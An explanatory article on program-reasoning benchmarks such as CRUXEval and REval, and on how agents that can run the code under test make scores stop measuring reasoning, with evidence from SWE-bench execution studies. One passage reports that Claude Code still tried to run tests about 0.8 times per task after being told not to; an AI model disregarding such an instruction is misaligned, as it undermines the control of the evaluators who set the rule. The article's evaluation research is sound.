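# Program-reasoning benchmarks when AI agents can run the code

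## What do program-reasoning benchmarks ask, and what can an agent do that a bare model cannot?

In a program-reasoning benchmark, a language model reads a piece of code and states what it does, for example what it prints for a given input. Researchers use these benchmarks to find out whether a model can follow a program's steps without running it. In more familiar coding tests, such as HumanEval, the model instead writes code from a short description. The best-known program-reasoning benchmarks date from 2024, and their designers had in mind a model that could only reply in text. Many models now work as agents, which can send commands to a computer and read the results, so they can run the program in the question.

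### One function, five questions

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, print the following Python function as a sample problem (the line numbers are an addition):

```
1  def f(nums):
2      count = len(nums)
3      for i in range(-count+1, 0):
4          nums.append(nums[i])
5      return nums
```

The function takes a list of numbers, copies some of them to the end, and returns the longer list. It is the code under test, meaning the program the question is about. Benchmark designers have asked several kinds of questions about code like this.

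| Kind of question | Put to this function | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | What does f([2, 6, 1, 3, 1]) return? | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6] |
| Input prediction | Which input makes f return [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]? | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] |
| Value of a variable | For the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], what is nums just after line 4 has run for the second time? | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3] |
| Coverage | Does line 4 run if the input is [7]? | No |
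| Next line | Which line runs after line 3? | Line 4, or line 5 once the loop is over |

Predicting the output here requires keeping track of the list as it grows. The list starts with five numbers, so i runs through −4, −3, −2 and −1, and a negative index in Python counts from the end. The fourth number from the end is 6, so line 4 adds a 6 to the end of the list. The third number from the end is now 3 instead of 1, so the next round adds a 3. The last two rounds each add a 6. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which matches the result of reading all four added numbers from the original list.

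Input prediction requires working backward from the output. For an input of *n* numbers, line 4 runs *n* − 1 times, so the function returns 2*n* − 1 numbers. The given output has nine numbers, so the input must have five. Since the function only adds to the end of the list, those five must be the first five numbers of the output. GPT-4 incorrectly proposed [2, 6, 1], for which the function returns [2, 6, 1, 6, 6]. *CodeReasoner* (2025) calls output prediction forward reasoning and input prediction backward reasoning.

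### CRUXEval and its successors

CRUXEval, which Gu and colleagues at MIT and Meta released in January 2024, consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the matching output. Given a function, the model must predict either the output from the input (output prediction) or the input from the output (input prediction).

Gu and colleagues used Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, to write the functions. They gave it the name of one of 69 built-in Python operations on text, lists or dictionaries, and had it write a function using that operation along with five test inputs. Each prompt also included two hand-written examples, one of which was the function above. The model produced about 102,000 functions, and running them on the test inputs gave about 489,000 input-output pairs.

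Filters then removed most of that material. A function had to be between 75 and 300 characters long and finish within two seconds. It could not import other software, behave randomly or use decimal arithmetic. In whole-number arithmetic, at least one of the numbers had to be 3 or less, and the length of text and lists was similarly capped. The researchers drew 800 functions at random from what remained.

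They kept the problems easy so that a model would not have to do heavy calculation or remember much. They thought a computer science graduate could solve each one, and that a good programmer could do so in about a minute without scratch paper. They did not expect a language model to replace an interpreter (the software that runs Python code) on arbitrarily complex programs, but they considered following a few simple steps a basic requirement. A program grades each answer by running the function and checking that the input produces the output. In input prediction, any input that produces the given output is therefore correct, even if it differs from the recorded one.

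In 2024 GPT-4 had the best results on CRUXEval, with 75% on input prediction and 81% on output prediction. It used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps before it answers. Without the written steps it scored 67% and 63%. The larger gain on output prediction makes sense, because there the written steps can follow the program line by line. Code Llama 34B, also with chain of thought, scored 50% and 46%. Some of the failures looked odd at the time. GPT-4 got 54 of the output questions wrong in all ten of its attempts. One of them involved a function that returns one phrase for numbers between 0 and 1,000 and another phrase otherwise, and GPT-4 put 6173 in the first group. Current models answer nearly every CRUXEval question correctly.

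In another 2024 result, extra training that made one model better at writing code did not measurably improve its predictions of what code does. WizardCoder 34B is a version of Code Llama 34B trained further on material from OpenAI's models, which raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%. On CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues found no improvement over the original Code Llama distinguishable from noise, which they put at about 1.5 percentage points for each model. The CRUXEval project page also reports that replacing variable names with placeholders such as x1 and x2 changed scores by less than 3%, so the models were not relying much on helpful names.

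Other groups soon extended the idea. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) kept output prediction but used human-written code, with 479 questions drawn from 85 programming-contest problems. Each problem is dated so that evaluators can leave out those a model may have seen in training. *CRUXEval-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended input and output prediction to 19 programming languages by having models translate the Python functions and testing each translation. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced REval, a benchmark that combines output prediction with the last three questions in the table.

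Chen and colleagues also score whether a model's four answers are consistent with one another. A model receives partial credit if it gets the early questions right and the later ones wrong, but no credit for naming the right output after getting an earlier step wrong. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 75% on the individual questions and 42.5 out of 100 for consistency, so a correct output did not guarantee that the model had the steps right.

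More recent benchmarks use harder code or finer questions. *CodeSense* (2025) covers single statements, branches, and the state of a loop during and after its run. In *The Path Not Taken* (2026), the model lists every line that runs for a given input, then changes the input so that the program takes a different branch. Some of this work responds to CRUXEval's simplicity, and *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) reports that CRUXEval problems inflate models' apparent ability. Some benchmark programs also run for much longer. In one case from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), a short loop runs 1,002 times, and the model must give the values of three variables after the 501st iteration.

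### What an agent adds

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The model itself produces only text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions.

The harness typically gives the model a list of tools, such as one that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and the command to run. The harness has the command run and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model may then make another call or give its final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing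 the harness and the model together.

The commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps them away from the evaluator's own systems and data. A typical example is Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from running the code under test, and it may provide the software to do so. If an evaluator chooses Docker, a common sandboxing system, and configures nothing further, the default is a container with the official Python 3.12 software and no network access, according to *Sandboxing*, a page of UK AISI's Inspect documentation. Adding the shell tool then gives the agent access to a Python interpreter.

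Suppose the function above sits in the sandbox in a file called sample.py, and the question is what it returns for [2, 6, 1, 3, 1]. The agent can answer with one command:

```
python3 -c "from sample import f; print(f([2, 6, 1, 3, 1]))"
```

The sandbox returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6], and the agent copies that into its answer. To write the command, the agent needs only the file name, the function name and the input, all of which are in the question. It does not need to know what lines 2 to 5 contain. GPT-4 got the answer wrong because the list grows while the loop reads from it, but this doesn't affect an agent that runs the code. If the function appears only in the text of the question, the agent has to paste it into the command first, which takes no more understanding of the code.

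An agent can answer the other questions in the table with small variations on the same approach. A print statement under line 4 shows the variable's value on each pass through the loop, and Python comes with a tool that reports which lines have run. Input prediction is less direct, because an interpreter runs programs only forwards. The agent has to propose an input, run the function on it and compare the result with the target, but it can guess again if the result is wrong. A bare model that settles on [2, 6, 1] can't run the function to check its answer. Gu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an interpreter can simply do output prediction and can greatly help a model with input prediction.

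Such a test produces two kinds of record with easily confused names. A transcript records the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic notes that people also call this a trace or a trajectory. An execution trace records the sequence of lines the program ran and the values of the variables at each step. Chen and colleagues collected execution traces for REval with a tracer, a program that records the current line and the local variables as the code runs. For the sample function and its five-number input, the execution trace has eleven steps: line 2 once, line 3 five times, line 4 four times and line 5 once. The transcript of the agent that ran the command above can be as short as a question, a tool call, a result and an answer, with none of the list's intermediate states. A bare model that reasons in writing may write out all eleven steps, but these are predictions and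 can differ from the execution trace.

CRUXEval, REval and LiveCodeBench's execution task each give the model one prompt and take one written reply, which Anthropic describes as the main way of testing earlier language models. Their designers had no need to forbid running the code, because the models they tested had no tools to run it with. Gu and colleagues got CRUXEval's correct answers by executing each function, and Chen and colleagues got REval's from a tracer, so an agent with a shell can use the same kind of tool that produced the answer key. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* also takes its correct answers from execution, but its 2026 protocol explicitly switches off tools, retrieval and code execution, a restriction that was unnecessary in the 2024 setting. The model receives the source code and the input and must answer without those aids,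 which is called model-only evaluation.

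## Why does a score stop measuring reasoning once the agent can run the program?

A score on a program-reasoning benchmark is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Anyone who treats it as a measure of reasoning assumes the model found its answers by working through the code. That assumption is fairly safe for a model that can only reply in text, since its main alternatives are guessing and remembering the question from training. But an agent with a shell can run the program and copy the answer from its output, and the grading program gives a copied answer the same credit as one reached by reasoning.

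### Construct validity

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the ability a test is meant to measure, and "construct validity" for the degree to which the score measures it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, where construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability in question. For output prediction, the construct is the ability to work out what a program does without running it.

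Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, because a score also depends on who takes the test and under what conditions. For example, a score on CRUXEval's 800 questions can be good evidence of program reasoning when it comes from a bare model, but may be very poor evidence when it comes from an agent that can run the code.

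Messick described two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to that ability. Some irrelevant features make a test too hard for certain people, as when difficult wording in a science test holds back poor readers. Others make it too easy, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Messick called this construct-irrelevant easiness, and it makes scores "invalidly high". An interpreter in the sandbox makes output prediction too easy in the same way.

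Whether a skill or tool is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct, which is the ability the test is meant to measure, and Messick warned that people will disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of a broader ability that includes communication. Running code in an interpreter is irrelevant help if the construct is following code unaided, but it is part of the ability if the construct is finding out what a program does by any available means.

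Benchmark designers therefore need to state which construct their benchmark is meant to measure, and many don't. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examines eight benchmarks that test agents on software work. Two state their construct explicitly, and the researchers had to infer it for the other six. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Where a term has no agreed definition, they suggest stating what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. A program-reasoning benchmark could add that copying a program's output is not reasoning either.

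### Calculators in mathematics tests

Schools had a similar argument about calculators. Loveless (2004), in *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps*, used data from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running test of American pupils. Ten arithmetic questions for nine-year-olds appeared in two versions of the test, and a randomly selected group of pupils had calculators available. These are the shares of correct answers in 1999:

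| Operation | Pencil and paper | Calculator available |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| Subtraction | 59.7% | 89.2% |
| Multiplication | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| Division | 48.3% | 77.1% |
| Average of the four | 57.2% | 85.3% |

The calculators raised the pupils' average score by 28 points and also hid most of the differences between their skills. The gap between their best and worst operations shrank from 36 points on paper to 12 with calculators. Multiplication was their weakest operation on paper, but with calculators they scored slightly higher on it than on addition.

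Whether pupils' arithmetic seemed to improve over time depended on whether they had calculators. Between 1990 and 1999, the average on the same ten questions fell by 1.9 points on paper and rose by 2.4 points with calculators available. These differences are large, although ten questions are a small sample of arithmetic and Loveless knew only which pupils had calculators, not which ones used them.

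Calculators mattered much less in tests of more advanced mathematics. Morgan and Stevens (1991), in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations*, gave calculus exams to nearly 7,000 students. One section had 40 questions that could be solved without a calculator, and about half the students were allowed to use one. Having a calculator substantially improved performance on only three of them.

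Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995), in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, gave high-school students 70 questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, and let a random half use calculators. Calculator use could raise or lower a question's validity as a measure of mathematical reasoning, depending on the question. For example, it could help by preventing an arithmetic slip from spoiling an otherwise correct solution.

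How much a tool changes what a score measures depends on how much of the tested work the tool does. A calculator does all the work in a multiplication question but little of it in most calculus questions. An interpreter does all the work in output prediction, because the question asks for exactly what the interpreter produces.

Tools also complicate comparisons between tests. Test makers often put two tests on a common scale by including some of the same questions in both. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, found that this works only if both groups answer the shared questions under the same calculator rule. By the same logic, a CRUXEval score from a model without tools in 2024 and one from an agent in 2026 are not on the same scale, even though the questions are identical.

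### The score as a mixture

A simple formula shows how much information about reasoning survives. Suppose an agent runs the code on a share *e* of the questions and answers the rest by reasoning. Let *x* be its accuracy when it runs the code and *r* its accuracy when it reasons. For now, also suppose that it picks the questions to run at random, so that the remaining ones are no easier or harder than the rest. Out of *N* questions, it gets *e·x·N* right by running and (1 − *e*)*·r·N* right by reasoning. Adding these and dividing by *N* gives its score *S*:

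*S* = *e·x* + (1 − *e*)*·r*

In output prediction, *x* should be close to 1, with occasional errors such as a mistyped input or a miscopied result. The examples below use *x* = 0.99 and compare a weak reasoner with a strong one, which get 40% and 90% right without running any code.

| Case | Weak reasoner (*r* = 0.40) | Strong reasoner (*r* = 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither runs anything | 40.0% | 90.0% |
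| Both run 95% of the questions | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| The weak one runs all, the strong one half | 99.0% | 94.5% |

In the second case, a gap of 50 points has shrunk to 2.5. When *e* and *x* are equal for both agents, the difference in their scores is the difference in their reasoning ability multiplied by 1 − *e*, which is 0.05 here. On a benchmark of 800 questions, only 40 would measure reasoning. The standard error of the weak reasoner's accuracy would be about 8 points on those 40 questions, compared with less than 2 points on all 800.

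In the third case the order reverses. The formula can be rewritten as *S* = *x* − (1 − *e*)(*x* − *r*), where the second term is what an agent loses by not running everything. For each question left to reasoning, the weak reasoner loses 0.59 points of accuracy on average and the strong one loses 0.09. The weak one therefore scores higher if it leaves less than about 15% as many questions to reasoning as the strong one does (0.09 divided by 0.59). If the strong reasoner leaves half of the questions to reasoning, the weak one scores higher if it leaves fewer than about 8%.

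A reversal of this kind occurred in experiments by Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (a different group from the one behind REval). They tested six models on 14 tasks from mathematics, logic, planning and similar areas, with various instructions about whether to use text or code. Some of the OpenAI models also had Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run Python before it answers. On multiplication of large and small numbers, the results for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini were as follows:

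| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Told to answer in text only | 38% | 26% |
| Code Interpreter, free to choose | 84% | 100% |
| Code Interpreter, told to use code | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4o was better at multiplying in text but scored lower with Code Interpreter because it used the tool less often. Adding one instruction to use code removed the difference. The 16-point gap in the middle row therefore reflected how often each model used the tool rather than how well it could multiply unaided.

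Newer models also differ in how often they run code. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on product tasks instead of program reasoning, gave eleven models a tool for running code and sorted their tasks by whether each model always, sometimes or never used it. Seed-2.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each had sizeable groups of all three kinds. For some other models, the groups of tasks with little or no code use were too small to support firm conclusions. The harness's instructions and tools also affect how often a model runs code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* notes that such design choices shape agents' results on software tasks in general.

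### Why the questions an agent did not run don't solve the problem

An evaluator with the transcripts could try to recover *r* by scoring only the questions where the agent didn't run the code. This would work if the agent chose at random when to run it, as in the formula, but in practice its reasons are often related to how hard the question is.

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues saw this in the multiplication task. GPT-4o correctly answered in text when the numbers had few digits, and wrote code when they had many. Its errors were on problems between these extremes, where it often answered in text when it should have used code. The problems it answered in text were easier than average, so its accuracy on them overstated how well it multiplied without code.

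A made-up benchmark shows how large the error can be. Half of its questions are easy and half are hard. By reasoning alone, the agent gets 95% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right, so its true reasoning accuracy is 57.5%. If it runs the code on all the hard questions and reasons about the easy ones, its accuracy on the questions it did not run is 95%.

The score can also understate how well an agent reasons. Some programs are difficult to run because they need missing software or take too long, and these may also be the most difficult to follow by reading. An agent that runs whatever it can would then reason only about the hardest programs, and its accuracy would appear to be 20%. Readers can't tell from the score which of these patterns occurred.

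More generally, *r* is an average over two groups of questions. Write *r*₀ for the agent's reasoning accuracy on the questions it did not run, and *r*₁ for the accuracy it would have had by reasoning about the ones it did run. Then:

*r* = (1 − *e*)*·r*₀ + *e·r*₁

The evaluator can observe *r*₀ and *e* but not *r*₁, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because the agent never answered the questions it ran by reasoning alone. If the agent runs 95% of the questions and gets 90% of the rest right, its true reasoning accuracy could be anything from 4.5% to 99.5%. Even if it runs only half, the range is from 45% to 95%. More questions of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, because they would not show how the agent would have answered without the interpreter.

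### What running settles for each kind of question

The value of *x*, and how much reasoning goes into it, depend on the question.

| Kind of question | What running provides | What remains for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Output, value of a variable, coverage, next line | The answer, in one run | Write the command and copy the result |
| Input prediction | A check of each proposed input | Propose inputs until one passes |
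| Universal property (a claim about all inputs) | A counterexample, if the agent tries the right input | Show that the claim holds for inputs it has not tried |

Scores on the questions in the first row lose their meaning most completely, since following the code plays no part in getting the answer.

Input prediction keeps some of its difficulty when an agent can run the code, but being able to check guesses is a large advantage. Gu and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt each CRUXEval question ten times, and at least one attempt was right on 735 of the 800 input questions, or 92%. Running the function on all ten guesses would have shown which one to submit, so GPT-4 could have scored about 92% instead of 75% without reasoning any better. It might have scored even higher by seeing why a guess failed and trying again. For some functions, an agent can also write a short program that tries thousands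 of inputs and reports the first one that produces the required output.

Claims about all inputs are different, because each run tests only one input. For example, one might claim that the function from the previous section returns 2*n* − 1 numbers for every list of *n* numbers. A run on the empty list disproves this, because the function returns no numbers and the formula gives −1. If the claim is restricted to lists with at least one number, every run will be consistent with it, but runs can't prove it because there are infinitely many such lists. Counting the rounds of the loop, as in the previous section, proves it for all of them.

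If a function has only a few possible inputs, such as the four combinations of two true-or-false values, an agent can try them all. In general, though, no finite number of runs can prove that a property holds for every input, that a program always halts, or that two programs always agree. But an agent that tries a thousand inputs, finds no exception and guesses "yes" will often be right, so a benchmark that grades only the yes-or-no answer can reward running the program here too.

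### Separating code from execution

A model may do better with an interpreter because the code gets run, or because having to write its solution as a program makes it think more carefully. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues found that answering directly with code completely solves several tasks. When GPT-4o was told to answer with code, which the researchers then ran, its score rose from 38% to 100% on multiplication and from 71% to 100% on a symbolic task called Letters. But this comparison changes both the form of the reasoning and how the answer is produced, so it can't separate the two explanations.

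Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, added a condition in between. They used 40 tasks with checkable answers, including arithmetic, sorting, graph problems and scheduling-like optimisation problems, with 1,113 different problems in all. Six models attempted each problem three times in each of three conditions:

| Condition | What the model writes | What produces the answer | Accuracy |
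|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Reasoning in ordinary language, with code forbidden | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program, followed by a description of its steps | The model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | The same Python program | A Python interpreter | 48.84% |

Comparing words with simulated code isolates the effect of writing the solution as a program, because the model works out the answer itself in both. The difference was 0.15 percentage points (95% CI −0.30 to 0.61), which is not distinguishable from zero. Comparing simulated with executed code isolates the effect of execution, because the program is the same. Executed code scored 31.47 points higher (95% CI 29.20 to 33.71). Running the program therefore accounted for nearly all of executed code's 31.6-point advantage over words, and that advantage grew as the problems got harder.

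In a problem-by-problem comparison of the two code conditions, the interpreter got the right answer and the model's simulation did not in 33.08% of cases. In only 1.61% of cases, the program was wrong or crashed but the model still answered correctly. It follows that both were right in 15.76% of cases. So when a program produced the right answer, the model that had written it predicted that answer only about a third of the time (15.76 out of 48.84). This task is close to output prediction, except that the model also saw the original problem and could have answered from that.

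Tong and colleagues also tested whether a program leaves out something useful that reasoning in words contains. They had models translate their programs into ordinary language, then gave a model the problem with either the translation or the original reasoning in words. Both helped compared with the problem alone, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. They support this with a simplified mathematical model, which assumes that code and words contain the same essential information and that words add only irrelevant variation. Code can't be the worse format under that assumption, but the conclusion depends heavily on it, and the researchers acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in practice.

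The scores are low partly because the models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were not the strongest available in 2026. However, the results generally held in a smaller check with frontier models. Unlike in program-reasoning benchmarks, the model also had to write the program itself, and about half the time the program did not give the right answer. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues found the same problem on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks, where GPT-4o scored 52% in text and 40% with code. In output prediction, the question already includes the program, so an agent with an interpreter should do far better than 49%.

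In another experiment, from *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two models first solved one step of a reasoning problem by writing and running a program. The researchers left the program and its output in the conversation, told the models they could no longer run code, and gave them examples for the next step. Each model could make a prediction and revise it up to three times. The working program and the chance to revise were of almost no use to models that couldn't run code. The larger model got 0.4% right both before and after revising, and the smaller one went from 0.2% to 0%.

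### Direct comparisons on program-reasoning tests

The most direct evidence would come from testing the same model on CRUXEval with and without an interpreter. No such comparison appears to have been published. The result is easy to foresee for output prediction, but the size of the gain on input prediction is unknown for current models.

The closest match is *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026), which compares models without tools and agents with tools on CABRA, a set of five types of task involving programs that deal with mathematics, text strings or arrays. As the tasks became more complex, the models without tools tended to make more errors, while the agents' accuracy remained nearly perfect. This held broadly across task and program types.

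To check whether the agents did well on CABRA because they had better models, the researchers compared agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same models without tools. They made a similar comparison for GPT models. On most measures, accuracy still fell more steeply without tools, so they concluded that the agents did well because of their tools, not their underlying models.

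## If agents can run code, why measure reasoning without it?

Most people who program with a model use it inside an agent that has an interpreter. Model-only evaluation removes the interpreter, so a critic can object that the score describes a system nobody uses. Human programmers also run code to find out what it does. Running a program is more reliable than predicting its output, so an agent that predicts when it could run the code is a worse agent. A benchmark that rewards prediction may therefore push developers to train for the wrong thing. On this view, a useful test gives each agent its usual tools and measures how many tasks it completes.

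Agents routinely run code. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,745 public transcripts from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in open-source Python projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its patch (the changes it makes). The transcripts covered four harnesses and twelve models. Every combination ran tests, and the average was 8.8 runs per task. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.0 runs in one harness, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 18.7 in another.

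The objection is weaker if learning to follow code unaided also makes a model a better agent, or if agents do much of their work by reading code even when they could run it. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

### Does the skill carry over to agent work?

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) trained Code World Model, an open model, partly on execution traces. The team expected a model that had learned what code does, not only what it looks like, to write better code. To see what each kind of training data contributed, they trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters that differed only in the last seventh of their training. They tested these models on CRUXEval and, after some further training, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people had screened for quality.

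| Special data in the last stage | CRUXEval output | CRUXEval input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus execution traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| The same, plus recorded agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding execution traces raised the output prediction score by 29 points but did not change the repair score. Adding agent sessions raised output prediction by 0.6 points and repair by 3.7. A large gain on a program-reasoning benchmark therefore does not by itself show that a model has become a better agent.

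However, the experiment doesn't show that the skill is useless to agents. The models were small and solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. With 500 tasks, each repair score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of three or four points. The small models also weren't trained with reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for success), as the full-size model was, which might have taught them to use their predictions while fixing bugs.

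In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use its predictions. They trained Code World Model to solve programming-contest problems and to predict what contest solutions print. At test time, the model wrote a solution, predicted its output on the problem's example tests, and compared the predictions with the expected outputs. It then submitted the solution or revised it, up to nine times.

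| Method | First set (282 problems) | Second set (287 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to solve, one attempt | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Revises using its own predictions | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Revises using real execution | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Predicted outputs gave about half the improvement that real ones did. Without the extra training, the same procedure lowered scores. The original Code World Model lost 4.8 points on the first set and 7.4 on the second, and another open model, Qwen3-32B, lost 10.6 and 20.1. Maimon and colleagues saw models mispredict the outputs and ignore the feedback. So the skill can help with coding if a model predicts well enough and has learned to act on its predictions, at least on single-file contest problems. But real execution still worked better, as one would expect from the objection.

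### What agents lose when they can't run tests

Lin and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, in which they kept each agent's model and harness the same and changed only its access to execution. They used four conditions:

| Condition | Instruction to the agent | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Do not run tests or project scripts | The instruction, plus missing project dependencies |
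| Quota | Spend at most 1 or 3 points (a test run costs 1, a script 0.3) | The instruction only |
| Budget-guided | Run anything, but bear in mind that each run has a cost | The instruction only |
| Unrestricted | No limit | None |

Three agents attempted 200 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from a related set called SWE-bench Lite. Since the quota condition came in two sizes, each agent made five attempts per task, for 3,000 attempts in all. These are the shares of tasks solved in the two extreme conditions:

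| Agent (model) | Task set | Prohibited | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B) | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| | Verified | 13% | 14% |

The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, scored 1.25 points lower on average when they were not supposed to run tests. The average score of OpenCode, an open-source agent with a much weaker model, did not drop. For Claude Code, the restriction also cut token use (the amount of text the model reads and writes) by more than half and running time by about half.

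The restriction did not fully stop Claude Code from running tests. It still tried about 0.8 times per task, and missing dependencies stopped only about a quarter of these attempts. It got a usable pass or fail about 0.4 times per task, compared with about five times when unrestricted. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated its Verified runs with the harness blocking the test commands, and Claude Code solved 63% instead of 64%. Agents in the prohibited condition could also still use a basic Python interpreter for one-line commands, so the experiment measures the value of running a project's tests and scripts, not the value of running any code at all.

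None of the differences is statistically significant, but 100 tasks per comparison is too few to rule out a modest loss. Only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. In 21 of the commercial agents' 400 pairs of attempts, only the attempt with unrestricted execution succeeded, and in 16 only the attempt without it did. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing execution runs from a gain of about 1.7 points to a loss of about 4.2.

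Patterns in the transcripts may explain why the loss was small. The commercial agents made a single edit in 54% to 66% of their attempts. On tasks they solved in both conditions, they changed at least one of the right files more than 95% of the time, with or without execution. Their own tests were also a poor check on whether a patch was correct. Among the tasks Claude Code failed in both conditions, it had tested the patch it wrote with execution allowed on 80, and its tests had passed at least once on 65 of those. Codex had tested its patch on 52 such tasks, and its tests had passed at least once on all of them.

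*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the Verified tasks while writing new test files on only 2.4% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% and wrote new test files on 83.6%. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files changed the number of solved tasks by at most 13 out of 500. The agents could still run existing tests, so this is weaker evidence about execution itself.

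Other agents lost far more. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, 2026) told agents not to run Python for any purpose, including one-line commands. They tested the agents on all 500 Verified tasks and averaged the results over three rounds.

| Model | No execution | With execution | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 69.5% | 80.2% | 10.7 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 56.9% | 71.3% | 14.4 points |
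| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 59.4% | 69.6% | 10.2 points |

The two experiments differ in their models, harnesses, tasks and how strictly they ban execution, so it isn't clear which difference explains the gap. The larger losses support the objection, since a score without execution would badly understate what these agents can do. But the same models kept 80% to 87% of their scores without running anything. Much of what people use these agents for therefore depends on understanding code by reading it.

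Some of that success could come from memory, because the SWE-bench fixes are public. Lin and colleagues compared each agent's patches from the two extreme conditions, reasoning that an agent reciting a memorised fix would write the same patch in both. The patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex. Recitation is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, though a model could still remember which file a fix belongs in.

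### Reasoning about execution when real tests are available

Running a program shows what it does with a given input, but the agent still has to choose the input and know what the right result would be. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had to write a function that recognises items that aren't books, such as DVDs. It tested its function on "DVD" and "Audiobook", got the right answers and submitted it. The hidden tests also included "dvd" in lower case, which the function didn't recognise. The agent could have found this error by running the function on "dvd", but it hadn't tried that input.

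The example comes from Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution*. They built a harness called DeskCheck, after the practice of tracing a program by hand. It makes the model predict what code will do at several points in a repair, and it runs real tests only in the last stage:

1. In the exploration stage, the model reads the files most likely to matter and makes no changes.
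2. In the localisation stage, it picks paths through the program that might lead to the bug. It makes up an input for each path and follows the code step by step until the behaviour goes wrong.
3. In the repair stage, it writes a patch, predicts how the patch will behave on several inputs, and revises it if a prediction doesn't match what the issue asks for.
4. In the audit stage, it lists the requirements in the issue and traces the patch on an input for each one.
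5. In the validation stage, it works out unusual inputs and their correct outputs, turns them into tests and runs them.

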